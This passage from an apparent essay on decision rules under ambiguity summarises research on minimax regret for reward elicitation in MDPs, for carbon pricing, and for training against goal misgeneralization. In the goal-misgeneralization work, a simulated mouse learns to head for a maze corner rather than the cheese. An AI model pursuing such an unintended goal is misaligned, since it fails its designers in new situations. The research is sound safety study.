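If the agent will see data before choosing, it needs a response to every possible data set, so the number of possible policies grows enormously. Guggenberger and Huang (2025), in *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play*, consider a choice between two treatments after 300 observations of each. Even after they use symmetry to shrink the problem, more than 10¹³⁰⁰⁰ policies that don't randomise remain. They avoid checking them all by treating the problem as a repeated game in which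 the policymaker and Nature take turns, each making the best reply to the average of the other's past choices. The policymaker's reply needs only Bayes' rule. After 51 minutes on a desktop computer, the largest regret was 0.0069, which matches the known minimum.

In the forest example without data, this procedure leads the agent towards planting with probability 5/6, while Nature's weight on T1 approaches 1/6. Finding Nature's best reply takes the most computation, and the amount grows exponentially with the number of unknown quantities. A short list of translations needs little computation, because Nature only has to pick one of them.

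### Asking only about the rewards that matter

Regan and Boutilier mainly aimed to find out what someone wants with as few questions as possible. Each question asks whether one reward is at least b, the midpoint of its current range, so either answer halves the range. They compared two ways of choosing the next question. The first is to ask about the reward with the widest range. The second is to multiply the width of each range by how often the agent's current policy, or the adversary's, would collect that reward, and ask about the reward with the largest product. The second method therefore ignores rewards that neither policy would collect.

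They tested this on 20 random MDPs with 10 states and 5 actions, so each had 50 unknown rewards. A simulated user answered truthfully. When the agent used minimax regret and the frequency-based questions, its largest regret reached zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per reward. At that point, 67.8% of the original uncertainty remained, measured by the total width of the ranges. Asking about the widest range left 15.6% of the uncertainty but reduced regret more slowly, because many answers did not affect the choice of policy.

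The agent usually had a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions, and needed the rest to prove that the policy was nearly optimal. The forest agent could also get by with fewer questions. If its designers say that a hillside of cloned aspen is worth more than the present forest, it can start planting without asking whether the gain is 10 or 10,000.

In a larger test, the agent divided computing resources between two servers as demand changed. The problem had 90 states and 10 actions, which gave 900 reward entries. Under minimax regret, the agent's questions covered 12% of the entries on average, and its regret was almost zero after 200 questions. Under maxmin, with the same method of choosing questions, its questions covered 68%.

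These gaps reflect both the choice of policy and the questions asked, because the frequency-based questions depend on the current policy, so each rule led to its own questions. In the random MDPs, the minimax regret agent had a higher worst-case value than the maxmin agent after the earliest questions. Maxmin chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value, so this would be impossible if both agents had the same information. The minimax regret agent's advantage must therefore have come from better questions.

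The simulated user also had a definite value for every reward, which designers who have never thought about clones may lack.

### Training against an adversary

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) also use minimax regret in training, to try to reduce goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Suppose a simulated mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese, and the cheese is in the top-left corner of nearly every training maze. The mouse may learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese.

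Their first theorem shows how ordinary training can allow this. Suppose that the possible total reward in each maze is between 0 and 1, and that the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner then gets, on average, at most 0.01 less reward than the best policy would. If training can stop at any policy within 0.01 of the best, it may stop at this one, though the theorem doesn't prove that it will. The resulting mouse would fail in any maze where the cheese wasn't in the corner.

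Under minimax regret, an adversary chooses the mazes where the mouse's regret is highest. A mouse that ignores the cheese would face mazes with the cheese far from the corner, where its regret is high. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of the minimax regret solution is also within ε of the best possible value, whatever mix of mazes it later encounters, provided the adversary could have chosen them.

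They tested three tasks on a 13-by-13 grid:

- Cheese in the Corner is the task just described.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese and a dish are together in most training mazes but in separate places in the test.
- In Keys and Chests, the mouse needs a key to open each chest and gets a reward only for chests. Most training mazes have 3 keys and 10 chests, and the test mazes have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that values keys for their own sake wastes time collecting them.

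The share of training mazes that resembled the test ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with additional runs at 0% and 100%. Ordinary training drew mazes at random from this mix. One regret-based method stored mazes with high estimated regret and trained on them repeatedly, and another also edited the stored mazes to produce similar ones.

With ordinary training, the mouse pursued the wrong goal until the share reached about 10% in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. All the regret-based methods succeeded at 1% in Cheese in the Corner, and some at lower shares. The editing method was robust in all three tasks at every share above zero when a program supplied the exact regret. In Cheese on a Dish, ordinary training was less robust even after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods were after 200 million.

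Training often failed to find the minimax regret policy when the informative mazes were very rare, because the adversary could not store mazes it had never seen. If none of the training mazes resembled those in the test, the method worked only when its edits could create mazes that did, for example by moving the cheese.

In Keys and Chests, the method had no program to calculate the best possible score in each maze, so it used the highest score the mouse had achieved there. The mouse rarely did well by luck in mazes with few chests, so this estimate was too low and made regret in those mazes look small. The editing method then did worse than ordinary training. The regret-based methods were also slower, taking about 80 minutes instead of 40 on one high-end graphics processor for each of the two cheese tasks.

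Maxmin training failed because its adversary looked for mazes with the lowest reward. For most training mixes, about 80% of the mazes it stored were impossible to solve because walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. The mouse learned almost nothing from them and did badly even in ordinary mazes. Similarly, a maxmin forest agent ignores its designers' notes because no policy can improve its worst case.

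These results apply only indirectly to an agent that does not know its own goal. The adversary chooses environments, not goals, and the training reward always comes from the true goal. If nobody could say whether the mouse should want the cheese or the corner, moving the cheese would reveal the ambiguity without resolving it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave to future work the case where the true goal is unclear in rare situations.

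The theorem is also strong because the mouse can see which maze it is in. One policy can be the best in every maze, with a largest regret of zero. The forest agent can't see which translation is correct, and the lowest it can get its largest regret is 1.67.

### Several rules on one climate model

No comparable test from 2025 or 2026 appears to cover alpha-maxmin or smooth ambiguity for agents with uncertain rewards. The nearest recent work, *Singular Control in Inventory Management with Smooth Ambiguity* (2025), applies the smooth rule to managing an inventory, where the ambiguity is about probabilities. No one seems to have tested all four rules on an agent with an ambiguous goal either.

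The closest comparison comes from climate economics. Van der Ploeg and Rezai (2017), in *The Agnostic's Response to Climate Deniers*, ask what a government should do if it is unsure whether human emissions cause global warming. They work with DICE, a widely used model of the economy and the climate, and a version of it in which emissions don't affect temperature. They apply expected value, maxmin, minimax regret and smooth ambiguity, but alpha-maxmin only in the extreme case of α = 0.

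Suppose the government must either put a price on carbon or do nothing. Measured as a share of current world GDP, pricing carbon is worth 17% if climate scientists are right and 34% if deniers are right. Doing nothing is worth 0% and 41%, respectively. Maxmin and minimax regret both favour a carbon price, while α = 0 favours doing nothing. The table shows how the choice changes under different assumptions. The limits for expected value and α follow from the paper's welfare figures.

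| Assumptions | Regret of pricing if deniers are right | Regret of doing nothing if scientists are right | Expected value favours pricing if the weight on deniers is below | Alpha-maxmin favours pricing if α is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7% | 17% | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Damage rises faster with temperature | 12% | 189% | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Slower economic growth | 5% | 11% | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| More concern for future generations | 160% | 968% | 0.86 | 0.14 |

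Maxmin and minimax regret favour pricing in every row. A companion working paper, *Climate policies under climate model uncertainty*, extends the comparison of maxmin, minimax regret and the α = 0 rule to the climate modules of three established models and a sceptic's version.

A government that can choose any price and maximizes expected value charges $21.10 per ton of carbon dioxide in 2020 if it has no doubt about the science. The price falls to $19.10 if it gives the deniers a weight of 10%, and to $10.80 at 50%. Ambiguity aversion brings the price back up. With equal weights and an aversion coefficient of 800, a government using the smooth ambiguity rule acts as if the deniers' weight were only 20%, and charges $17.10. As the coefficient grows, its policy approaches the maxmin policy, which is the best one if the scientists are right.

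As in Dominitz and Manski's climate example, greater caution leads to more action here, because the worst outcome comes from doing nothing if the scientists are right.

The government is unsure how the world works, but both views of the climate use the same measure of welfare, so the comparison avoids the problem of putting different goals on one scale. The last row of the table shows how large that problem could be. In that row the government's goal changes, because it discounts the future less and is less averse to inequality between generations. The best carbon price if the scientists are right rises from $21.10 to $91.30, and the regret of doing nothing rises from 17% of current world GDP to 968%. Van der Ploeg and Rezai treat this as a separate scenario. If a government were unsure which of the two goals was right and measured regret under both in shares of current GDP, the same inaction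 would have about 57 times as much regret under one goal as under the other.
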